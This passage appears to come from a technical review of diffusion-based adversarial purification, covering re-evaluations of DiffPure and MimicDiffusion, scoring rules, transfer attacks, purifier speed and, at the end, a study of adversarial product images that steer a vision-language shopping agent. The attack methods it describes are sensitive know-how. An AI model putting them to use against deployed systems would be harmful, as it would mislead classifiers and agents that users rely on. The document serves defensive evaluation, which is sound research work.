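Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined the code behind the later attacks and report problems in every earlier implementation of exact gradients. Some were small programming errors. For example, a widely used library for stochastic equations rounds the time steps, so the attack could evaluate the network at slightly different times on the forward and backward passes. Most attacks also averaged too few runs, because standard software purified copies of the image one after another. Kassis and colleagues ran the copies in parallel, using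 up to 128 on CIFAR-10.

Their most serious finding is that earlier attack code mishandled purifiers that use the input to guide denoising. In these purifiers, the input affects the result through both the guidance and the noised image, but the code ignored its effect through the guidance. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which common software does not compute by default.

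MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input image only as a guide, so an attack that omits the gradient through this guidance has no useful gradient at all. The MimicDiffusion paper reported a robust accuracy of 92.67% on CIFAR-10, which is higher than many purifiers achieve on unattacked images. With the missing gradient restored, accuracy fell to 25.78% when the defender took a majority vote over 128 purified copies, and to 2.73% when a single misclassified copy counted as a successful attack. Much as with Defense-GAN, the original score was high because the attack lacked a useful gradient through the purifier.

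DiffPure has no such guidance, and its robust accuracy fell less. It kept 48.05% when scored on a single run, although the attack took only ten steps. Kassis and colleagues compare this with the 62.11% reported by Liu and colleagues, and attribute the difference to better gradients. That comparison looks doubtful, because Liu and colleagues reported 62.11% for a version of DiffPure whose diffusion model they had fine-tuned on perturbations. They reported 55.96% for the ordinary version, which would make the drop about eight points instead of 14.

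Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. If the score function were exact, a purifier given the input x would return the image x̂ with a probability proportional to

p(x̂) · exp(−α‖x̂ − x‖² / 2(1 − α))

where p is the density of natural images and α is the share of the original signal that survives the noising, as in DiffPure's equations. The result would have to be both natural-looking and close to the input, which seems to rule out adversarial outputs. But the score function is a neural network, and its errors depend on its input. Kassis and colleagues prove that an attack with accurate gradients optimises the whole denoising path, including those errors, and so steers the purifier towards images the classifier gets wrong.

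The theorem shows why one shouldn't treat the purifier as a fixed filter, but it doesn't establish how far an attacker with a small budget can steer its output. Even a perfect score function would leave some risk, because a natural image close to the input can belong to another class or be one the classifier gets wrong.

### One run, ten runs or a vote

Most evaluations purify the finished adversarial image once and check the label. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that this understates the danger, because purification is random and an attack that fails once may succeed when the attacker submits the same image again. They count an image as robust only if it survives all of several runs, usually ten.

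The rule for counting an image as robust makes a large difference. Suppose the system labels an attacked image correctly on 95% of runs. The image passes 95% of the time if it is tested once, about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) if all ten runs must be correct, and almost always if the defender takes a vote over ten runs.

Kassis and colleagues applied both rules to DiffPure with a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16. They purified ten copies of the image at each step of AutoAttack and stopped at the first success. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17.19% under the worst-case rule and 39.45% under a majority vote. On ImageNet, with a WideResNet-50-2, the figures were 12.11% and 29.69%.

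The 17.19% figure is due more to the scoring than to the gradient. An attack of 100 steps with ten copies each gives the attacker up to 1,000 draws. If the draws were independent, an image that the system labels correctly 99.9% of the time would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000, so part of the drop would occur with hardly any attack. The results for BPDA confirm this, since it leaves DiffPure with about 81% accuracy when scored on one run but only 32.81% under the worst-case rule. Using the full gradient instead lowers accuracy by about 16 more points. The gradient matters much more under a vote, where accuracy is 72.27% against BPDA and 39.45% against the full gradient.

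Both rules are valid, but they suit different systems. A spammer can send the same picture thousands of times and needs only one copy to get through, so a spam filter should be judged by its worst case. A system that sees an image once, or can purify it many times and vote on the results, faces a different risk. Kassis and colleagues recommend voting, and describe the improvement over the worst-case score as partial but meaningful.

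*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* argues against stopping at the first failure, because doing so counts lucky random draws as successes for the attack. It treats the purifier as a noisy estimate of the deterministic classifier that would result from averaging over infinitely many runs. To estimate that average, it saves the finished adversarial images and then purifies each one 50 times.

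Scored this way on CIFAR-10, DiffPure keeps 42.75% accuracy under exact gradients, and 45.69% with one purified copy per image. Under the same procedure, DiffAttack's adversarial images leave DiffPure with 55.49% on one run and 61.57% over 50, so the attack looks much weaker than its published 46.88% suggests. Kassis and colleagues, who disagree with *MEFA* about scoring, reached a similar verdict after re-implementing DiffAttack with corrected gradients. They found that its extra objective made no difference on CIFAR-10 and weakened the attack on ImageNet. DiffHammer's special treatment of vulnerable runs brought no reliable gain either.

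The *MEFA* results also show that a single run can be noisy. In three trials on the same 60 images, single-run accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 copies per image, accuracy ranged only from 55.00% to 58.33%.

More surprisingly, averaging lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy by about three points, while raising its standard accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33%. If only two labels are in contention, a vote over 50 runs will classify an image correctly about nine times in ten when each run has a 60% chance of being right, but only about one time in 20 when each run has a 40% chance. Voting therefore helps against attacks that fail on most runs and hurts against attacks that succeed on most. Averaging raised robust accuracy from 80.39% to 86.08% under BPDA, and from 70.00% to 77.65% under ℓ2 attacks with exact gradients. It did not help against the strongest ℓ∞ attacks, so the gain that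 Kassis and colleagues found comes from comparing a vote with the worst case rather than with a single run.

### DiffPure's score from 2022 to 2026

All scores in the table are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The classifiers are WideResNets, and the table gives the size where it matters. APGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size.

| Study | Classifier | Attack and gradient | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
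|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 28-10 | AutoAttack, adjoint | One run | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | 28-10 | PGD with EOT, adjoint | One run | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | 28-10 | AutoAttack, surrogate | One run | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | 28-10 | PGD with EOT, surrogate | One run | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | 28-10 | DiffAttack | As published | 46.88% |
| *MEFA* | 28-10 | DiffAttack | Average of 50 | 61.57% |
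| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet | AutoAttack, full gradient | One run | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 28-10 | Full gradient | All of 20 final runs correct | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 70-16 | AutoAttack, full gradient | All of 10 runs correct at every step | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 70-16 | AutoAttack, full gradient | Vote of 10 | 39.45% |
| *MEFA* | 28-10 | APGD with EOT, exact gradient | One run | 45.69% |
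| *MEFA* | 28-10 | APGD with EOT, exact gradient | Average of 50 | 42.75% |

Three groups using different code measured DiffPure's single-run score at 46.84%, 48.05% and 45.69%. Each test used between 256 and 512 images, so each score has a standard error of two to three points and the three results are indistinguishable. The two scores for a vote or an average, 39.45% and 42.75%, are also close, despite the argument over scoring. This agreement is the best reason to think that the gradients are now roughly right. The single-run score has hardly changed since 2023, whereas it should have kept falling as attacks improved if the defence still depended on faulty gradients.

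The table also suggests that Lee and Kim's advice against AutoAttack applies less generally than it seemed to. In the *MEFA* tests, robust accuracy over 50 copies is 41.76% under ordinary PGD, one point lower than under APGD. Both attacks averaged their gradients over the same number of runs, so the 17-point gap that Lee and Kim found probably came from how AutoAttack handled randomness, not from its search method.

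Other diffusion purifiers and related methods lost more robustness. A version with discrete steps fell to 35.29% in the *MEFA* tests. The Langevin purifier by Hill and colleagues had scored 54.90% under BPDA. A version retrained with a smoother network scored 49.80% under BPDA but only 6.08% under exact gradients. Hill also took part in the *MEFA* study.

### Perturbations that spread across neighbouring pixels

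A majority vote did not protect DiffPure against every attack. Kassis and colleagues reasoned that the purifier's noise easily masks perturbations that change each pixel independently, and that smooth changes across groups of neighbouring pixels should survive it better. They limited these changes with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two images look to a person, and did not limit how much any individual pixel could change.

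DiffPure's accuracy was at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10, even with a vote over 128 copies, and 0.00% on ImageNet. These scores don't belong in the table because the attack's perturbations can exceed 8/255. The weakness isn't specific to purifiers, since accuracy was only 0.78% when the classifier was adversarially trained. In their study of shared vulnerabilities, Wang and colleagues also describe the attack as less effective than their own under the same LPIPS limit.

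*TARO* repeats the test on CIFAR-10 with a DiffPure built on a newer diffusion model and finds 0.0% accuracy. The paper's proposed purifier does substantially better, including on adversarial images made for DiffPure. Both results come from the designers' own tests, which can miss a lot, as MimicDiffusion showed.

### Newer purifiers

Nguyen and colleagues agree that the adjoint method can overstate robustness, and they tested their purifier, NADD, with full gradients. It scored 44.23% on ImageNet, well above the 22% to 34% that DiffPure scored under exact gradients in the *MEFA* tests. But NADD's score comes from AutoAttack, while the *MEFA* scores come from PGD on only 100 images. Nguyen and colleagues also ran PGD with EOT, using a tenth as many steps on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, and took the scores of rival purifiers from the original papers. NADD may well be more robust than DiffPure,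 but the margin is unknown until someone attacks both with the same code.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, increase the randomness instead. An ordinary reverse step keeps much of the old noise and adds a little new noise. Theirs estimates the clean image, x̃₀, and then noises it again from scratch:

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̃₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) · n

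with a new n every time. When they varied the share of new noise from none to all on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD with EOT rose steadily. They combined this sampler with guidance from the input, to keep the object recognisable, and report an advantage of more than 20 points over earlier purifiers under a strong attack.

More randomness in the sampler also makes the attacker's gradient noisier, which weakens an attack that averages a fixed number of runs. Some of the gain could disappear if the attacker averaged more runs. The guidance also needs checking, given what happened to MimicDiffusion. Oddly, Zhang and colleagues found that guidance made a purifier with deterministic reverse steps less robust than one without guidance, which suggests that guidance can give the attacker a clearer signal when there is little noise.

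There is a better argument for ADBM, which trains the diffusion model to turn attacked images into clean ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that purifiers need both unpredictability and a real ability to remove perturbations, and training on perturbations is the obvious way to gain that ability. But the main experiments in *DiffBreak* and *MEFA* do not include ADBM, and Wang and colleagues list it without attacking it. Whether it would withstand these attacks better than DiffPure remains an open question.

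### Attackers who cannot see the purifier

Diffusion purifiers do much better against attackers who can only submit images and observe the output. Kang and colleagues tried two such black-box attacks on DiffPure with the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit. One estimates gradients from small random changes to the image, and the other is Square Attack. DiffPure's accuracy was 83.37% under the first and 82.81% under the second, about six points below its standard accuracy. That might be good enough for a defender who can keep the whole system secret.

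But attackers don't need access to a purifier if they can develop their attack on a similar one. In transfer tests by Wang and colleagues, adversarial examples made with a short diffusion purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against eight other systems. Simple filters and JPEG compression raise that average, but the attacks still succeeded 63.6% of the time against DiffPure. Wang and colleagues counted only images that every system had classified correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes did not inflate these rates.

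The attacker in this test knew the classifier, which is more than a true black-box attacker knows but much less than a white-box attacker does. This is realistic, since anyone can download a public classifier and a public diffusion model. Adversarial examples transferred poorly in one direction, from a weak purifier to strong diffusion purifiers.

Wang and colleagues conclude that randomly switching between purifiers may not help if the same perturbation works on all of them. MagNet's random choice between autoencoders had failed in the same way.

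### Adversarial training at the same budget

In 2022, DiffPure led the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size by about five points. That classifier scores 63.44% on the full test set. It is an ordinary deterministic network with usable gradients, the kind AutoAttack was designed for, so its score has no source of error comparable to DiffPure's. DiffPure now scores 42% to 48%, so adversarial training leads by roughly 15 to 20 points.

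The gap is wider when the comparison is with the top-ranked models. By 2024, the leading entries on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 scored above 70%, using larger networks and extra training images. DiffPure's original score would no longer have ranked first, even if it had been accurate.

The gap between adversarial training and DiffPure is smaller on ImageNet. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the 2022 comparison scored 37.89%, while DiffPure fell to 28.13% under DiffAttack and about 22% under exact gradients. With a DeiT-S transformer, adversarial training scored 35.50% and DiffPure fell to 32.81%. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, neither method is clearly better, since adversarial training scored 78.32% and re-evaluations of DiffPure range from 64.06% to 79.45%.

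The claim that purification had overtaken adversarial training doesn't hold for ℓ∞ attacks. The case for purification against unfamiliar attacks is also weaker, because DiffPure's scores of about 70% with a ResNet-50 under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks were measured with the same adjoint gradients. If its ℓ∞ score dropped by 25 points there too, it would be slightly below the 49.0% of a classifier trained on ℓ∞ attacks. Under the larger ℓ2 budget in that test, it could lose just as much and still be far ahead of the same classifier, which scored 19.2%. None of the re-evaluations repeated that comparison, although it was the strongest argument for using a purifier.

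### Two declines that are hard to compare

Defense-GAN's score fell from almost 99% to 3% on MNIST. DiffPure's fell from 70.64% to between 39% and 48% on CIFAR-10, excluding the worst-case scores, and from just over 40% to between 22% and 34% on ImageNet. DiffPure kept more than half of its original score on much harder images, which suggests that more of its reported robustness was real than Defense-GAN's.

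These figures don't show which family is more robust. The attack on Defense-GAN could move an image by an ℓ2 distance of 4.0, nearly three times the average needed to fool an undefended MNIST classifier. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74, about four times the 0.43 that Carlini and Wagner needed for an undefended classifier. By this crude measure, DiffPure faced the larger budget, but the norms and classifiers differ too much for the comparison to be reliable.

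The two purifiers also faced different kinds of attack. Better gradients alone reduced Defense-GAN's score only to 55%, and it took a new method, searching over latent codes, to reduce it to 3%. Almost all the work on attacking DiffPure has tried to compute its gradient more accurately, and that approach seems to have reached its limit at the usual ℓ∞ budget. An attack that avoids the purifier's gradient, as the latent-code search did, could still lower DiffPure's score.

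## Speed, image size and purifiers that need one step

The many steps that make diffusion purifiers slow to attack also make them slow to use. DiffPure takes more than ten seconds to purify a photograph that an ordinary classifier labels in about 0.06 seconds, which is far too slow for uses such as self-driving cars. Newer diffusion purifiers replace a hundred or more steps with a handful, or with just one. This removes most of the advantage that GAN purifiers might otherwise have kept where images must be classified quickly.

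### What the running times depend on

Samangouei and colleagues timed Defense-GAN on a TITAN X graphics card. Nie and colleagues timed DiffPure on a V100, a newer and faster card. Each time is for one image.

| Purifier | Image | Steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN, ten starts | 28×28, greyscale | 200 | 0.675 |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 100 | 10.56 |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.1 | ImageNet, 256×256 | 100 | 11.13 |
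| DiffPure, t* = 0.15 | ImageNet, 256×256 | 150 | 17.14 |

Defense-GAN's running time grows with L, the number of gradient steps in its search for a latent code. Each step runs the generator forwards and backwards and uses the previous step's code, so the steps can't run in parallel. From a single starting point, 50 steps take 0.137 seconds and 200 take 0.543 seconds. Searches from different starting points can run in parallel, so twenty take only about 50% longer than one.

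DiffPure takes longer as t* increases because there is more noise to remove and its steps have a fixed length. Each step takes about a tenth of a second. At t* = 0.1, the defended system takes 190 times as long as the classifier alone on CIFAR-10 and 179 times as long on ImageNet. Time doesn't have to grow with t*, since a sampler can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, and Nie and colleagues expected faster samplers to help.

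Defense-GAN is about 16 times as fast as DiffPure in these figures, even on an older graphics card. But its generator has only a few layers and produces tiny greyscale images. Realistic faces need a much larger generator, and searching for a code then takes hundreds of passes through it. The encoder in the CelebA-HQ test avoids the search, so purification takes one pass through the encoder and one through the generator. It was also the most robust of the three GAN inversion methods in that test.

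Running times for the same purifier can differ widely between papers. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.6 seconds for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, using RTX 3090 cards, compared with 10.56 seconds in the original paper. Its ImageNet time of 13.3 seconds is much closer to the original figures. The team probably purified the small CIFAR-10 images in batches. A single 32×32 image leaves most of a graphics card idle, so purifying many together lowers the average time per image, but it doesn't help a system that has to respond to a single image immediately.

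### From a hundred steps to one

A deterministic sampler follows a fixed path from a noisy image to a clean one. A consistency model learns to jump from any point on that path straight to the end. If xₜ and xₛ are two points on the same path, at noise levels t and s, the network f must satisfy

f(xₜ, t) = f(xₛ, s)

and, when there is almost no noise, it must return its input unchanged. Together, these conditions force f to give the clean image at the end of the path, whatever the noise level. During training, an existing diffusion model takes a step from a noisier point to a less noisy one, and the loss penalises any difference between f's outputs at the two points. This is a form of distillation, in which a fast network learns to reproduce the results of a slow one.

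*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to build a purifier called OSCP. An encoder compresses the image, the consistency network removes the noise in one pass, and a decoder rebuilds the image. The paper reports 0.1 seconds per image and 74.19% robust accuracy on ImageNet.

Ordinary consistency training doesn't suit attacked images. Since f must return its input when there is almost no noise, it would return an attacked image with the perturbation still in it. Lei and colleagues therefore make the perturbation fade out along with the noise. If z is the compressed clean image, δ the perturbation and n Gaussian noise, the network trains on

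√α · z + √(1 − α) · (n + δ)

where α is again the share of the signal that survives the noising. A second term in the loss penalises the distance between the network's output and z.

However, this creates a mismatch between training and use. In a real attack, the perturbation is already part of the image before the purifier adds noise, so its weight is √α, whereas in training it is √(1 − α). At α = 0.9, the weight is 0.95 in use and 0.32 in training, and the two are equal only at α = 0.5. *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) derives a different weight, which matches real use at the noisiest point of the path and falls to zero at the clean end. Its purifier takes about 0.2 seconds per image.

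Huang and colleagues compare it with other defences on CIFAR-10, using WideResNet-70-16 classifiers. The ℓ1 norm in the table is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. The adversarially trained classifier has the highest accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

| Defence | Standard | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure | 92.50% | 42.20% | 44.30% | 60.80% |
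| ADBM | 91.90% | 47.70% | 49.60% | 63.30% |
| DBLP | 94.8% | 58.4% | 64.4% | 59.4% |

DBLP does best of the purifiers under ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Huang and colleagues also mark it as the best under ℓ2, but their figures put it behind ADBM and DiffPure. DiffPure's 42.20% is close to what the later full-gradient attacks found, so the attack on DiffPure, at least, was probably strong. The re-evaluations of DiffPure left open whether purification still does better against unfamiliar attacks. The table suggests that it does, since DiffPure, even with its lower ℓ∞ score, is far ahead of adversarial training under the other two norms.

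OSCP and DBLP restore an image in one pass, as APE-GAN does, but neither is a hybrid of GANs and diffusion models. Their losses consist entirely of distances between images or their compressed codes, with no GAN discriminator, and the "adversarial" in the OSCP paper's title refers to attacked images. PuriFlow comes closer to a hybrid because it pairs ESRGAN with a diffusion model. OSCP and DBLP also train on attacked images, as APE-GAN and ADBM do, so there is the same uncertainty about how well they handle unfamiliar attacks.

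GANs have little speed advantage left. A GAN purifier with an encoder runs two networks once each, and OSCP runs only a few more. OSCP takes 0.1 seconds, which is less than Defense-GAN needed for a handwritten digit, though on different hardware.

### Why a fast purifier is easier to test

An attack that takes 100 steps and averages its gradient over 20 runs per step has to purify each image 2,000 times. DiffPure takes 10.56 seconds per purification, so doing these one after another would take almost six hours per image, not counting the time to compute gradients. A one-step purifier that takes 0.1 seconds would need just over three minutes. It also needs far less memory, so researchers can attack it with exact gradients on a full test set.

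An attacker saves the same time, of course, but the time an attack takes is a poor measure of robustness anyway.

OSCP's 74.19% result needs this kind of test. It is close to the 76.13% that an undefended ResNet-50 scores on normal ImageNet photographs, which is more typical of attacks that ignore the purifier. DiffPure also scored far higher under such attacks than in white-box tests. OSCP and DBLP also use a map of the edges in the input to keep the object recognisable. The attacker's perturbation can change that map, so a full attack has to follow the gradient through it too, as with MimicDiffusion's guidance.

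Fewer steps may mean less robustness. Liu and Wei found this for attackers who know the purifier's random numbers, and a one-step purifier has no later steps in which to add fresh noise. Training on attacked images may make up for both problems, but Liu and Wei's experiments don't cover distilled purifiers.

### Super-resolution without gradients

Guided purifiers are slower than DiffPure because many of them compute a gradient at every step. Dai and colleagues avoid this by blurring the image and then restoring it with ResShift, a diffusion model for super-resolution that needs only 15 steps. The blurred image guides the restoration, so ResShift needs no gradient for guidance. "Gradient-free" in the paper's title means that the purifier computes no gradients when it runs, though an attacker may still be able to compute gradients through it.

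The table gives their results on RTX 3090 cards. The attacks are AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and PGD at 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10, seconds | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, seconds | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 0.6 | 71.03% | 13.3 | 42.88% |
| GDMP | 2.2 | 71.18% | 62.8 | 68.78% |
| MimicDiffusion | 2.6 | 75.45% | 146.1 | 62.16% |
| Blur only | 0.00001 | 67.85% | 0.003 | 57.61% |
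| Blur and super-resolution | 0.07 | 82.02% | 1.1 | 69.75% |

The new purifier is roughly nine to twelve times as fast as DiffPure. Cutting ResShift to four steps reduces the time on ImageNet to 0.4 seconds, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 falls only from 67.61% to 65.30%.

The robust accuracies are much less convincing than the times. On CIFAR-10, the blur is a 2×2 average with no generative model, yet it scores within about three points of DiffPure. The attack is not strong if such a simple filter can defeat it two times out of three. In contrast, the best transfer attacks by Wang and colleagues nearly always got past a mean filter.

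Dai and colleagues ran adaptive attacks, and report 80.86% on CIFAR-10 and 66.87% on ImageNet under PGD with EOT. But their code for the blur blocks gradients, so these attacks differentiate only through the diffusion model. This is gradient masking, though they present it as a strength of the defence. The blur averages neighbouring pixels, which is a linear operation, so an attacker can write down its exact gradient.

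An attacker who ignores the blur could compute badly wrong gradients. The ImageNet filter replaces each pixel with the average of 14 neighbours, excluding the pixel itself. If the attacker treats the filter as if it did nothing, the gradient for each output pixel goes to the input pixel at the same position, which is the only one in the neighbourhood that doesn't affect that output.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their purified images can be of relatively low quality, and recommend using them mainly to detect attacks.

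### Full-size pages read by AI agents

Most of these tests use images of 256×256 pixels or smaller. AI agents that read web pages work with larger images, in which a few small words can determine what the agent does. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested diffusion purifiers on such images with an agent built on the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL-8B.

The agent answers questions about text in photographs in one task, and picks a requested product from five on a 960×540 shop page in the other. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product to make the agent choose it, and may change each pixel value by up to 64 levels. People can see these changes but still recognise the products. The main attacker knows the agent's model but not the defence, and designs some perturbations to survive JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur.

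Earlier purifiers shrink their input to the size the diffusion model was trained on. Lin and colleagues instead divided each image into overlapping 256×256 tiles, purified them separately and blended the results. They mainly tested a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer (DC), which adds more noise in the regions that the model attends to most. On unattacked photographs with text, shrinking the image lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 points because the small letters disappeared, while tiling lowered it by 4.0 points. On shop pages, accuracy fell by 16.5 points with shrinking and 3.0 points with tiling.

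The original DC runs its network 200 times per tile and takes 45.57 seconds for a shop page on an H100, a much faster card than the V100. A version with four network runs takes 1.05 seconds and is about as accurate, both with and without an attack. The total wait can be longer because the agent combines several purified copies. The 4.0-point loss on photographs with text is for a vote over 20 copies, which take 1.41 seconds each, or about 28 seconds in total if they run one after another. Averaging the scores of four copies is quicker but loses 10.8 points.

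Lin and colleagues compared DC with methods that need less compute, at settings that lowered the agent's accuracy on clean pages about as much as DC did. The table shows the agent's accuracy on 60 attacked shop pages.

| Defence | Clean points lost | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC, four network runs | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same, with more noise outside the attended regions | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
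| Diffusion, one noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Plain Gaussian noise, 16 levels | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |

Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 43 of the 60 pages, so JPEG and plain noise helped only a little. Heavier JPEG compression (quality 10) raised accuracy to 68.3% against the attacker who doesn't know the defence, but lowered accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 points. DC also did far better than the methods that need little compute when tested with a second model and on a separate set of pages. On those pages it scored 83.2%, compared with at most 44.0% for the other methods.

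The third row of the table shows that DC's attention map contributes little. Removing the map alone lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, which is within the margin of error. SSNI, which estimates how much noise each image needs, reached 56.7% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level that lowered accuracy on clean pages by the same amount. Its estimates hardly rose on attacked photos, because smooth perturbations looked like ordinary picture content. Most of the robustness therefore comes from the overall noise level. With a single level for the whole page, accuracy rose from 27.1% at 0.025 to 51.7% at 0.1 and 88.3% at 0.3, then fell to 81.7% at 0.4, where the purifier also lowered accuracy on clean pages by 15.5 points.

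The diffusion model is still necessary because it removes the added noise before the agent reads the page. On the standard schedule, a level of 0.2 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 90 brightness levels, more than the attacker's limit of 64. The strongest plain noise in the study had a standard deviation of only 32 and already lowered performance on clean pages by 6.5 points. A diffusion purifier can add nearly three times as much noise with a smaller loss.

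Diffusion's accuracy scores under adaptive attack are probably too high, because the attack ran for only 60 steps and averaged two noise draws per step. When Lin and colleagues extended it to 180 steps and added a restart on 20 pages, accuracy fell by another 15 points for the single noise level but only 2.5 for DC.
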